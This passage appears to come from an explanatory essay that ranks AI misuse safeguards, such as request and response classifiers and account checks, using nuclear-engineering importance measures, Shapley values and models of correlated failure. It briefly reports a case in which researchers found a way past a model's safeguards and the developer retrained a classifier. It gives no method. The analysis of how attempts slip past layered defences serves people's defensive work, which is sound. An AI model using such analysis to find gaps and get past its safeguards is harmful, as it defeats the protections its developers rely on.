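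Events in June 2026 give some idea of how fast a developer can act. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The government lifted the order 18 days later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms.

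So a developer can cut off access within a day and repair a known weakness within a month. The case is less informative about the other two months. Researchers had reported the weakness, so nobody had to detect it from attackers' behaviour, and it was a narrow bypass rather than a universal one. Anthropic also acted under a legal order, and a developer that had to decide for itself whether to disable its best product might take longer.

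The ability to shut down access quickly is hard to rank with the equations alone. It doesn't change E(r) on an ordinary day, so removing it from the basic model has no effect. In the simulation, removing it would let the risk climb past the threshold and stay there. Its rank therefore depends on how often the analyst expects the safeguards to collapse.

### Which assumptions could reverse the ranking?

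Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the basic model. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make each one conservative, so that the model overstates the risk. This helps when estimating total risk, but the ranking of safeguards can still be wrong, because a conservative assumption can undervalue one safeguard more than another.

The model assumes that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. If some could, safeguards that take time to act would rank lower. A ban that follows repeated warnings does little against someone who needs only an afternoon, while a classifier that blocks requests immediately remains as useful as before.

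The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year. As in the running example, an error in this number doesn't change the ranking, but the number may also depend on the safeguards. The imaginary developer reports the worst offenders to the authorities, which could discourage people from trying at all. The model includes the time an attacker loses to a ban but not the attempts that reporting deters, so it could rank reporting much too low.

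The third assumption is that attempts are independent. Dropping it doesn't change expected harm if each attempt keeps its own chance of success, because expected harm is a sum over attempts. Links between attempts then make some years worse and others better without changing the average. The ranking can change if attackers share what they learn, because sharing reduces the time needed to evade some safeguards but not others. Suppose classifiers delay each attacker by 20 days and identity checks by 10. A shared jailbreak might reduce the 20 days to almost nothing, but each attacker would still need an account, so identity checks would then rank first.

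The fourth assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An assistant might also make a successful attack more destructive. A safeguard that withheld that help would lower D, but the model would capture only the delay. Clymer and colleagues do show how to include measures outside the AI service, such as better-protected infrastructure. The analyst lowers the damage or the chance of success directly and leaves the evasion cost unchanged.

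The fifth assumption is the most likely to reverse a ranking. Under it, attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant, however long each one takes. Suppose the 20-day safeguard protects answers that an attacker could find in a library in 5 days. A sensible attacker would go to the library, so the safeguard adds only 5 days and ranks below the 10-day one. The equation can even make a guarded assistant look safer than no assistant, because the attackers in the model keep using the assistant when they would do better without it. An analyst can prevent this by never letting p_post fall below p_none. Attackers might also switch to another company's AI system, which would similarly limit how long a safeguard delays them.

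Finally, the model assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more, which makes patching look effective. The imaginary developer patches its test system after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner, on the assumption that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If an attacker could collect all 60 answers in one sitting, a single jailbreak would be enough for the whole project, and a patch the next morning would come too late.

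## What exactly does removing one safeguard measure?

To remove a safeguard from an event tree, an analyst sets its failure probability to 1 and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. In the running example, 10 units of harm a year get past all three safeguards. Without the request classifier (A), this rises to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 units. Without the response classifier (B) it rises to 100, and without the account checks (C) to 20. The removal effects are therefore 40, 90 and 10 units, and B ranks first.

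B's 90 units are the harm that only B prevents, from attempts that A and C would both let through. The removal effect leaves out harm that B stops but another safeguard would have stopped anyway, which makes it a narrow measure. Reactor engineers have ranked pumps and valves in a similar way since the 1980s, and they use this measure alongside several others.

### The standard measures

An importance measure is a number that ranks the parts of a system by their effect on the whole. The usual ones need only three totals from the risk model:

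- R_now, the risk with everything as it is
- R_without, the risk if one part has no effect
- R_perfect, the risk if that part never fails

Engineers combine these totals in four ways:

- Risk achievement worth = R_without / R_now
- Risk reduction worth = R_now / R_perfect
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R_now − R_perfect) / R_now
- Birnbaum importance = R_without − R_perfect

*On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues, 2019) credits Birnbaum with the first importance measure, in 1968. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that the system fails if the part has failed, minus the probability that the system fails if the part works. Fussell and Vesely's measure followed in the 1970s. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) then defined the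 two "worth" measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to find out how much a reactor's containment and its other safety functions matter.

In the running example, the measures come out like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Removal effect | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Risk achievement worth | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Risk reduction worth | infinite | infinite | infinite |
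| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birnbaum importance | 50 | 100 | 20 |

Risk achievement worth is useful for deciding what to protect. Vesely and colleagues recommended it for choosing the parts that most need maintenance and reliability checks. If a faulty software update switched off B, harm would rise tenfold, so the developer should watch B most closely. The removal effect always ranks safeguards in the same order, because it makes the same comparison as a difference instead of a ratio.

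Vesely and colleagues recommended risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve, and here all three safeguards tie on it. A perfect version of any one safeguard would stop every attempt, so R_perfect is zero in all three cases. The tie makes sense, because halving any one failure probability would halve the residual risk to 5 units. C is the lowest priority to protect, but it is as good a candidate for improvement as B. It may even be a better one, since a safeguard that fails half the time probably has some easily fixed faults.

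Fussell-Vesely importance always ranks parts in the same order as risk reduction worth, because one is a simple function of the other (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014, *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*). Its advantage is that it can be read as a share, the proportion of the total failure probability that one event accounts for (Xiao and Chen, 2024, *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation*). In the example, that proportion is 1 for each safeguard, because an attempt does harm only if all three fail.

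Birnbaum importance is useful for deciding what to study, because it measures how much the residual risk changes per unit change in a safeguard's failure probability. If B's true failure probability is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the residual risk is 11 units instead of 10. The same error in C's figure adds only 0.2 units. A red team with time for one more test should therefore test B if the developer is equally unsure about all three figures. If C's figure could be wrong by 0.3 and B's by only 0.02, the team should test C instead, because the error in C's figure could change the residual risk by 6 units and the error in B's by only 2.

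*On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) compares making a part fail-proof with breaking it. It suggests that the first effect would interest people who defend or upgrade a system, and the second would interest a saboteur. It also proves that both effects follow from Birnbaum importance when failures are independent. B's Birnbaum importance is 100. Multiplying it by B's failure probability, 0.1, gives the 10 units that a perfect B would save, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the 90 units that removing B would add. When failures are not independent, these calculations no longer hold, and discovering that a safeguard has failed is no longer equivalent to deleting it from the model, because the failure is also evidence about the other safeguards.

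### Why a single scenario adds nothing

With one scenario and independent safeguards, removal only repeats what the failure probabilities already showed. Let H be the harm without safeguards and let q_A, q_B and q_C be the failure probabilities. Then:

R_now = H × q_A × q_B × q_C

R_without A = H × q_B × q_C = R_now / q_A

The risk achievement worth of A is therefore 1/q_A. The unguarded harm and the other two safeguards cancel out. The ratios of 5, 10 and 2 in the table are 1/0.2, 1/0.1 and 1/0.5. An analyst could have obtained the same ranking without a risk model by testing each safeguard alone and sorting the results.

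The model becomes useful when safeguards cover different scenarios, fail on the same attempts, or provoke different reactions from attackers. Adding more scenarios doesn't help if every safeguard works equally well in all of them.

The strongest safeguard ranks first here because all three must fail before any harm occurs. The order reverses when any one of several failures is enough. In the earlier fault tree for C, stolen identities work on 0.2 of attempts and multiple accounts on 0.375. Closing off stolen identities would lower C's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.375, while closing off multiple accounts would lower it to 0.2, so the weakness that attackers can exploit more often matters more. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar result for the signals at a Moroccan level crossing, where they ranked vehicle failure above the less frequent alarm failure.

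### When the weakest safeguard covers more

In a second scenario for the running example, a fraud gang uses the assistant to write thousands of ordinary-looking business letters. Neither classifier finds anything to flag in any individual letter, so only the account checks, C, can stop the gang. Without safeguards, this scenario causes 200 units of harm a year, and C cuts that to 100.

| Safeguards in place | First scenario | Second scenario | Total | Removal effect |
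|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 100 | 110 | – |
| All but A | 50 | 100 | 150 | 40 |
| All but B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| All but C | 20 | 200 | 220 | 110 |

C now ranks first, although it still fails on half of the attempts it faces and B fails on only a tenth. The safeguards are unchanged, but C's removal effect has grown by the 100 units that C prevents in the second scenario, where it has no backup.

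The second scenario accounts for only a sixth of the unguarded harm, but for ten-elevenths of the residual risk. With several scenarios, risk achievement worth is an average of 1/q, where q is the safeguard's failure probability in each scenario (1 where it does not apply) and each scenario counts in proportion to its residual risk. A's figure is therefore:

(10/110) × 5 + (100/110) × 1 = 1.36

So a removal ranking places safeguards higher if they work where the present defences are weak. This is sensible for deciding what to protect, but it makes the ranking sensitive to scenarios that look minor. If the unguarded harm in the second scenario is X, C's removal effect is 10 + X/2, which is greater than B's 90 only when X exceeds 160. An analyst who estimated the fraud at 100 units instead of 200 would rank B first, and one who left it out would rank C last.

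The safeguards are also no longer equally worth improving. Halving C's failure probability would now save 55 units, while halving A's or B's would still save only 5. Fussell-Vesely importance is accordingly 1 for C and 0.09 for each classifier.

### The thresholds in American nuclear regulation

Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a rule from the US nuclear regulator, a power plant may classify its parts by how much they matter to safety and apply lighter requirements to the less important ones. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, wrote a procedure for doing this in 2005. A part becomes a candidate for the "safety-significant" class if it meets any of these conditions:

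- its Fussell-Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
- its risk achievement worth is above 2
- the risk achievement worth of a common-cause failure that involves it is above 20

Before a part that meets none of them can go into the lower class, the analyst repeats the calculation with high and low values for human error and common-cause failure, and a panel of experts reviews the result. The NRC accepted this procedure for trial use in May 2006. That version of its guidance was still the latest in February 2026, according to its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*.

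In the running example, whether a safeguard meets these thresholds depends on the measure used. With one scenario, A and B exceed the achievement threshold of 2 and C equals it. With two scenarios, the ratios are 1.36, 1.82 and 2, so none of the three exceeds it. A and B prevent as much harm as before, but their ratios fall because the second scenario raises the total they are divided by. All three safeguards still qualify through Fussell-Vesely importance.

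Engineers call this problem masking. NEI discusses plants where a deliberately pessimistic estimate of flooding risk dominates the total, and recommends calculating the measures twice, with and without that estimate. In the example, leaving out the fraud scenario restores the ratios to 5, 10 and 2. A developer whose model contains one large and doubtful scenario could do the same, or could report the effect of each removal in units of harm, since that effect doesn't shrink when another scenario is added to the total.

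The thresholds are partly arbitrary. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the regulator's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes a different rule that some plants used. It rated a part as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its achievement worth was above 2, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance alone was above 0.1 or its achievement worth alone was above 100. In the two-scenario example, that rule would rate only C as highly significant, whereas NEI's conditions select all three safeguards. The committee added that nobody knew how such choices related to the actual risk of an accident.

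A low ranking also has smaller consequences than the word "removal" suggests. Parts that the plant had traditionally treated as safety equipment but that score low get less demanding treatment, though the NRC does not allow the plant to take them out or let them stop working. Engineers delete a part from the model to decide how carefully to look after it, and AI developers could use the results the same way.

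### Removing several safeguards together

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that parts of a reactor can matter as a group even if no single one does. NEI illustrates this with three valves. Breaking one valve multiplies the risk by 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2, but breaking all three multiplies it by 54.

Group removal means taking two or more safeguards out of the model together. In the running example, removing both classifiers, A and B, leaves only the account checks, and harm in the first scenario rises from 10 units to 500. This group effect is 490 units, while the separate effects of A and B add up to only 130. The fraud scenario doesn't change this figure, since the classifiers don't affect harm in that scenario. C has the largest single removal effect in the two-scenario version, at 110 units, but the effect of removing both classifiers is more than four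 times as large.

This can lead to an expensive mistake. Suppose each unit of harm is valued at £1 million, and running A costs £45 million a year and running B costs £95 million. With the other classifier in place, A prevents 40 units of harm and B prevents 90. Each costs slightly more than the harm it prevents, so the manager responsible for it might reasonably propose dropping it. Dropping both would save £140 million but cause 490 units of extra harm, because B's removal effect rises from 90 to 450 units once A is gone. The developer should therefore recalculate the ranking after every removal.

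Testing every group of safeguards soon becomes impractical as the number of safeguards grows. Three safeguards form 7 groups, counting single safeguards, but ten form 1,023. With ten, an analyst can start with the 45 pairs and then add the larger groups that a single decision or event could plausibly disable, such as all those maintained by one team.

### Why removal effects are not shares of credit

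In the original one-scenario example, the three safeguards together prevent 990 of the 1,000 units. A manager might want to divide that total among them, but the removal effects add up to only 140 units. The other 850 come from attempts that at least two of the safeguards would have stopped, so they don't count toward any safeguard's removal effect.

The opposite approach is to start with no safeguards and add one. A alone would prevent 800 units, B alone 900 and C alone 500. These figures add up to 2,200 units, more than twice the harm the safeguards prevent together, because the total includes the same attempts two or three times.

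Calculating the effect of adding each safeguard is right for a developer who has none yet and must decide which to build first. With both scenarios in the model, adding A, B or C to an unguarded system saves 800, 900 or 600 units respectively, so C ranks last, although it ranks first by removal. The developer would build B first. The values of the other two depend on what is already there, and with B in place, adding C would save another 150 units and adding A only 80, so C would be the second choice.

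Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint achievement when each person's contribution depends on who else has joined. A safeguard's Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is its average contribution over all orders in which the safeguards could be added. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip believed that they were the first to notice the connection between such values and the importance measures of engineers. Three safeguards can join in six orders:

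| Order of adding | A contributes | B contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 800 | 180 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 800 | 90 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 900 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 900 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 400 | 90 | 500 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 450 | 500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 360 | 435 | 195 |

With more safeguards, an analyst can group the orders by which safeguards come before the one being measured. If there are n safeguards and s of them come before it, each such group has weight s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. C's contribution of 500 when it comes first has weight 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3, which matches its appearance in two of the six rows.

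Shapley showed that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole. Here 360 + 435 + 195 = 990.
- Symmetry: two safeguards that would add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- Null player: a safeguard that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: the share for two separate problems is the sum of the shares for each.

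Because the values are additive, those from the fraud scenario can be added to the earlier ones. C prevents 100 units there and the classifiers prevent none, so the values become 360, 435 and 295. C has the smallest share of the credit because it prevents less harm than either classifier. It still has the largest removal effect because more of the harm it prevents would get through without it.

### The case against Shapley values

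The averages include sets of safeguards that no developer would deploy, such as account checks (C) alone on a dangerous model. That case supplies 167 of C's 195 units. Across all three safeguards, about three-quarters of the total credit comes from cases where one safeguard is the only protection. If the developer would never operate without B, only the two orders that begin with B are realistic. Averaging those gives 60 units to A, 900 to B and 30 to C.

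The Shapley values also depend on what the analyst counts as one safeguard. If the developer's documents treat the two classifiers as a single safeguard with a failure probability of 0.02, the classifiers' value is 735 units and the value of the account checks (C) rises from 195 to 255. C itself has not changed, and its removal effect is 10 units either way. If bonuses or budgets depended on Shapley values, teams would have a reason to argue about what counts as one safeguard.

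Shapley values weight all orders of failure equally, which doesn't always match what happens in a working system. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip considered three identical parts, X, Y and Z, in a system that fails once Z and at least one of the others are down. If nobody repairs the parts, Z's failure is the one that brings the system down in two-thirds of cases, which is also Z's Shapley value. If engineers repair the parts and failures are rare, Z's share falls to half. AI developers patch their safeguards continually, so a safeguard's Shapley value may not match how often its failure is the decisive one.

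Despite these objections, Shapley values seem a defensible way to divide credit for the present level of safety among safeguards, as long as the list of safeguards is fixed in advance. Any such division has to compare the actual system with imaginary ones, and the four axioms at least make the rule explicit. Removal effects can't divide the credit because they leave 850 of the 990 units unassigned. But Shapley values are a bad guide to which safeguards to drop. In the one-scenario example, a developer who took C's 195 units as the effect of dropping it would overstate that effect almost twentyfold.

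### Why a ranking for spending also needs costs

None of these measures includes what a safeguard costs. With both scenarios in the model, halving C's failure probability saves 55 units a year and halving A's saves 5. Suppose again that a unit is worth £1 million. If halving C's failure probability required £60 million a year of in-person identity checks, it would cost more than it saved. If better training examples would halve A's failure probability for £1 million, the developer should buy them, even though A ranks far lower on every measure of improvement.

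A stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests too, so legitimate users bear part of the cost. Suppose a stricter setting halves A's failure probability and refuses an extra million legitimate requests a year. The 5 units it saves are worth £5 million, so the change is worthwhile only if the average refusal costs a user less than £5. A refusal may cost less than that for someone with an idle question, but this is unlikely for a biologist who loses a day's work.

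The acceptable number of refusals also depends on the other safeguards. If A were the only protection, halving its failure probability would save 100 units in the first scenario instead of 5, and the same million refusals would be worthwhile even if each cost up to £100. A setting that is reasonable for a classifier used alone may therefore be far too strict when it is used alongside other safeguards, so teams that tune their safeguards separately are likely to refuse too many requests.

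Reliability engineers have developed importance measures that include costs, such as maintenance and repair. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) reviews several of them. It also describes a different approach, which is to fix the reliability that the system must reach and look for the cheapest way to reach it. For AI misuse, the developer would set a limit on residual risk and compare whole sets of safeguards, taking into account the burden on users whose requests are refused. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly preferred to calculate how each option would change the risk of an accident, and to use importance measures only where that was not possible.

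Suppose the ceiling in the one-scenario example is 100 units a year. B alone meets it, and so do A and C together. B has the largest removal effect and the largest Shapley value, but the developer can meet the ceiling more cheaply without B if A and C together cost less.

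## How does the ranking change when safeguards fail together?

The removal effects of 40, 90 and 10 units assume that A, B and C fail independently, which is doubtful for A and B. In the earlier example with a mix of skilled and ordinary attackers, the two classifiers failed together on 0.04 of attempts, instead of the 0.02 expected if their failures were independent. That correlation is too weak to change the order of the safeguards, but a stronger one changes it.

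### A number for correlation

The correlation φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how far two safeguards fail on the same attempts. If their failure probabilities are p1 and p2, then:

P(both fail) = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the probability that both safeguards fail if their failures are independent. The second term raises that probability if the failures tend to coincide (φ above 0) and lowers it if one safeguard tends to work where the other fails (φ below 0). For A and B, the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12, so both fail on a fraction 0.02 + 0.12φ of attempts.

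Classifier B fails on 10% of attempts, and the two classifiers can't fail together more often than that, so φ can't exceed 0.67 here. It also can't fall below −0.17, because the probability of both failing would then be negative. The mix of skilled and ordinary attackers gives a φ of about 0.17.

### The ranking with correlated classifiers

Suppose φ is 0.5 for A and B, and C still fails independently of both. The classifiers now fail together on 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 of attempts, and the residual risk is 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 40 units, four times the earlier figure.

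| Safeguards in place | Harm, φ = 0 | Harm, φ = 0.5 | Removal effect, φ = 0 | Removal effect, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 40 | – | – |
| All but A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| All but B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| All but C | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| C alone | 500 | 500 | 490 | 460 |

C now ranks above A, although it still fails on half of the attempts that reach it. Four times as many harmful attempts now get past both classifiers and reach C, so it prevents four times as much harm. A's removal effect falls to 10 units because A catches few of the attempts that B misses.

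For any φ between these two classifiers, the removal effects are 40 − 60φ for A, 90 − 60φ for B and 10 + 60φ for C. C therefore overtakes A once φ passes 0.25. C never overtakes B, but the two tie at 50 units when φ reaches its maximum of 0.67. At that point A's removal effect is zero, because every attempt that gets past B also gets past A. To rank the three, a developer needs only good evidence of whether φ is above or below 0.25.

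In the earlier cost example, A cost £45 million a year to run and prevented £40 million of harm. With φ at 0.5, it prevents only £10 million, which makes dropping it much more attractive. But dropping A makes B as valuable as it was before, because removing B once A is gone adds 450 units whatever φ is.

Correlation also affects which improvements reduce risk most. A fails on 0.2 of all attempts, made up of 0.12 that B stops and 0.08 that B also misses. If engineers halve A's failure probability by fixing only failures that B already catches, the residual risk stays at 40 units. If they instead fix the 0.08 that both classifiers miss, and a few others, it falls to zero. Halving A's failure probability reduced the risk by 5 units when A and B were independent. When they are correlated, it can reduce the risk by anything from 0 to 40 units, so engineers should start with the attempts that get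 past both.

### Why the Shapley values keep the old order

With φ at 0.5, the three safeguards together prevent 960 units, and their Shapley values are 340 for A, 415 for B and 205 for C. With independent classifiers, the values were 360, 435 and 195. A loses 20 units and C gains 10, but A still has far more credit than C.

The two methods now disagree because the removal effect counts only what a safeguard prevents when it comes last, while the Shapley value averages what it prevents across all orders. Each safeguard comes first in a third of the orders, where A prevents 800 units and C prevents 500. Correlation doesn't change these large figures because a safeguard that comes first works alone.

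The correlation reduces A's contribution only when B is already in place. When A comes last, which has a weight of one third, its contribution falls from 40 units to 10. When A comes second, after B, which has a weight of one sixth, its contribution falls from 80 to 20. Each change lowers A's average by 10 units. C's contribution changes only when C comes last, rising from 10 to 40, which raises C's average by 10 units.

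As before, the Shapley values are a poor guide to which safeguard to drop. A's value is 340 units, although losing A today would raise the risk by only 10.

### Failures with a common cause

A φ of 0.5 doesn't show why safeguards fail together. Reactor engineers often attribute shared failures to common causes, which they measure with a beta factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines this factor, β, as the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. If each component fails with probability Q, common causes account for βQ and independent failures for (1 − β)Q.

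Suppose two similar classifiers each fail on 0.1 of attempts and β is 0.2. A common cause then defeats both on 0.02 of attempts, and each fails independently on another 0.08. Both fail on about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.026 of attempts, compared with 0.01 if all their failures were independent. A third similar classifier would lower this only to about 0.0205, and adding more can't bring it below 0.02 because the common cause would still defeat them all.

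Littlewood reports that earlier work on hardware had some data supporting beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. He repeats its example of a three-component system that works as long as at least two components do. To keep the system's failure probability below 0.001, each component's failure probability would have to be below 0.018 if failures were independent, but below 0.005 with realistic common causes.

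Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Suppose better training examples halve the rate of independent failures in the two similar classifiers, from 0.08 to 0.04, but don't affect the common cause. Each classifier's total failure rate falls by 40%, from 0.1 to 0.06. The joint failure rate falls by only 18%, from 0.0264 to 0.0216, and β rises from 0.2 to a third. An analyst who kept β at 0.2 would estimate the joint failure rate at 0.0143. He found little hard evidence on which assumption is right.

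A safeguard may need more than one β if it shares different weaknesses with different safeguards. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, studied a digital reactor-protection system with 16 processors. A fault could disable all 16, the four in one division, or the two in one rack. Their method gives each of these groups its own β, and the share of failures that are independent is one minus the sum of the βs. A response classifier could similarly share training data with the request classifier and servers with the account checks. If 30% of its failures come from the shared data and 5% from the shared servers, the remaining 65% are independent.

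When engineers have no failure data, they can estimate β by scoring a system's defences against common-cause failures. Bao and colleagues use a table of eight factors, each scored from A (worst) to E (best), with weights chosen by reliability engineers. β is 0.3 if every factor gets the worst score and 0.001 if every factor gets the best. The weights are for hardware, so a developer would need separate evidence before using such a table for classifiers.

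The standard models also require the components in a group to be alike, as Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, but A and B are not alike. Their joint failure probability of 0.08 could result from a common cause that defeats both on about 7.7% of attempts. That cause would account for 38% of A's failures but 77% of B's, so no single β describes both.

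### Attempts that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can fail together even if no event disables them and their developers never speak to each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why, using the example of several teams writing the same program separately so that a majority vote can correct one team's mistakes. Different teams tend to make mistakes on the same inputs because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

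In their model, θ(x) is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on input x. For safeguards, x is an attempt and θ(x) is its difficulty, the probability that a safeguard chosen at random from those that teams might build would fail on it. Two safeguards that separate teams build in the same way fail independently on any given attempt, so the chance that both fail on it is θ(x)². Averaging over all attempts gives:

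P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between attempts. The safeguards fail independently only if it is zero, meaning that all attempts that ever occur are equally hard.

Suppose 90% of attempts pass such a safeguard with probability 0.01, and 10% pass it with probability 0.91. Each safeguard then fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1 of attempts. Under independence, two would fail together on 1%. The actual figure is:

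0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

The second safeguard reduces failures only from 10% to 8.3%, and φ is 0.81. Nearly all the attempts that get through are hard ones, which both safeguards rarely stop. Ten safeguards of this sort would fail together on 3.9% of attempts. Under the independence rule, the figure would be one in ten billion.

Low average difficulty doesn't guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of 25% because the conditions differ. In their software example, difficulty varied and programs failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were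 independent. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding programs could make a majority vote less reliable if most programs failed on some inputs. This can't happen with A, B and C, because any one of them can stop an attempt. A safeguard that stops only what the others already stop wastes money, but by itself it doesn't let more attempts through.

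They doubted that a single coefficient could capture dependence that varies from input to input. Even a separate φ for every pair can miss some dependence. Three safeguards that each fail half the time can have a φ of 0 in every pair and still all fail together on 25% of attempts, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. In the running example, C therefore has to be independent of the joint failures of A and B, as well as of each classifier separately.

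The result applies to the average over all the pairs that teams might build. A particular pair could, by luck, never fail on the same attempt, but experiments with real programs have found many more shared failures than there would be if the programs failed independently.

### Building safeguards to be different

Separate teams that work in the same way will tend to find the same attempts hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the two functions rise and fall together:

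P(both fail) = (average of θ1) × (average of θ2) + covariance of θ1 and θ2

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can, so different methods can in principle do better than independence. Take the same numbers as before, but suppose each safeguard has trouble with a different 10% of attempts. Each still fails on 10% overall. They fail together on:

0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0019

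That is 0.19%, compared with 8.3% when both find the same attempts hard and 1% under independence.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini applied these models to computer security. Some security specialists had objected that probabilities don't suit deliberate attacks, because an attacker knows what he is doing. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the defender doesn't know when or how the next attack will come, and probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty.

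They describe three ways to make defences differ. Designers can have separate teams develop them, so that one team's misunderstandings don't spread to another. They can also force differences, for example by requiring different algorithms. If they know what each defence is bad at, they can tailor the others to those weaknesses. For the two classifiers, tailoring would mean training B on requests that got past A. Separation alone can at best make failures independent, while tailoring could in principle eliminate joint failures.

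How much redundancy helps depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers that direct internet traffic. A flood at one site leaves the other 12 working, and an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But one defect in software that all 13 share would let the attacker into every server with little extra effort, however far apart the servers are.

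They also consider an organisation that wants two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in. The two best detectors may not make the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. The organisation should therefore test them on each type of attack separately. If, within each type, at least one detector is equally likely to miss any attack, the organisation can multiply the two detectors' failure probabilities for that type, weight each product by the type's share of attacks, and add up the results. It can't do this calculation with only an average failure rate for each detector. The shares are also uncertain, since attackers choose them.

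The same tests can set an upper limit on joint failures without assuming independence. On any type of attempt, two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails. In the example where each safeguard has trouble with a different 10% of attempts, the better one fails on only 1% of each type, so both fail on at most 1% of all attempts, even if their failures within each type overlap as much as possible.

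### Removing a safeguard and seeing it fail

When safeguards tend to fail together, an attempt is more likely to get past the remaining safeguards if one has failed on it than if that one has been removed. In the running example with φ at 0.5, removing A leaves B and C to face the usual mix of attempts, and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of them get past both. If A is in place and fails on an attempt, the chance that B also fails is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, so the chance that the attempt gets past both B and C is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, four times as high.

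A's failure is evidence that the attempt is hard, but it doesn't make B any worse. Littlewood's example is an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the earlier example where 10% of attempts are hard, 91% of the attempts that get past a given safeguard are hard.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, adapt importance measures to this difference. They use Judea Pearl's notation, in which P(Y | X) is the probability of Y after someone observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability after someone makes X happen. To calculate P(Y | do(X)), an analyst deletes every arrow leading into X in the network. If the difficulty of an attempt influences both A and B, removing A means cutting the arrow from difficulty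 to A and setting A to "failed". The mix of easy and hard attempts stays the same, and so does B's failure probability.

Invented data for a car's camera illustrate the danger of confusing correlation with causation. Sunny weather brings bright light and also makes objects easier to detect, so the camera misses fewer objects when the light is bright. But in any given weather, it misses slightly more objects in very bright images than in medium ones. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened the images would raise the proportion of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would instead lower it to 5.39%.

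Gansch and colleagues define an interventional version of risk reduction worth, which uses the "do" operator to set the state of a cause instead of conditioning on observing that state. In their second example, the ordinary measure for objects that are partly out of sight is 2.49 and the interventional one is 1.97. The two differ because heavy traffic hides objects from one sensor and also confuses the other. An unobstructed object therefore suggests light traffic, and the ordinary measure for obstruction includes some of the benefit of light traffic. The two measures agree when the causes in a fault tree are independent, so engineers could ignore the difference in simpler models.

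The same change to risk achievement worth has a large effect in the running example. Overall, 0.04 of attempts get past all three safeguards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing after seeing this safeguard fail | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
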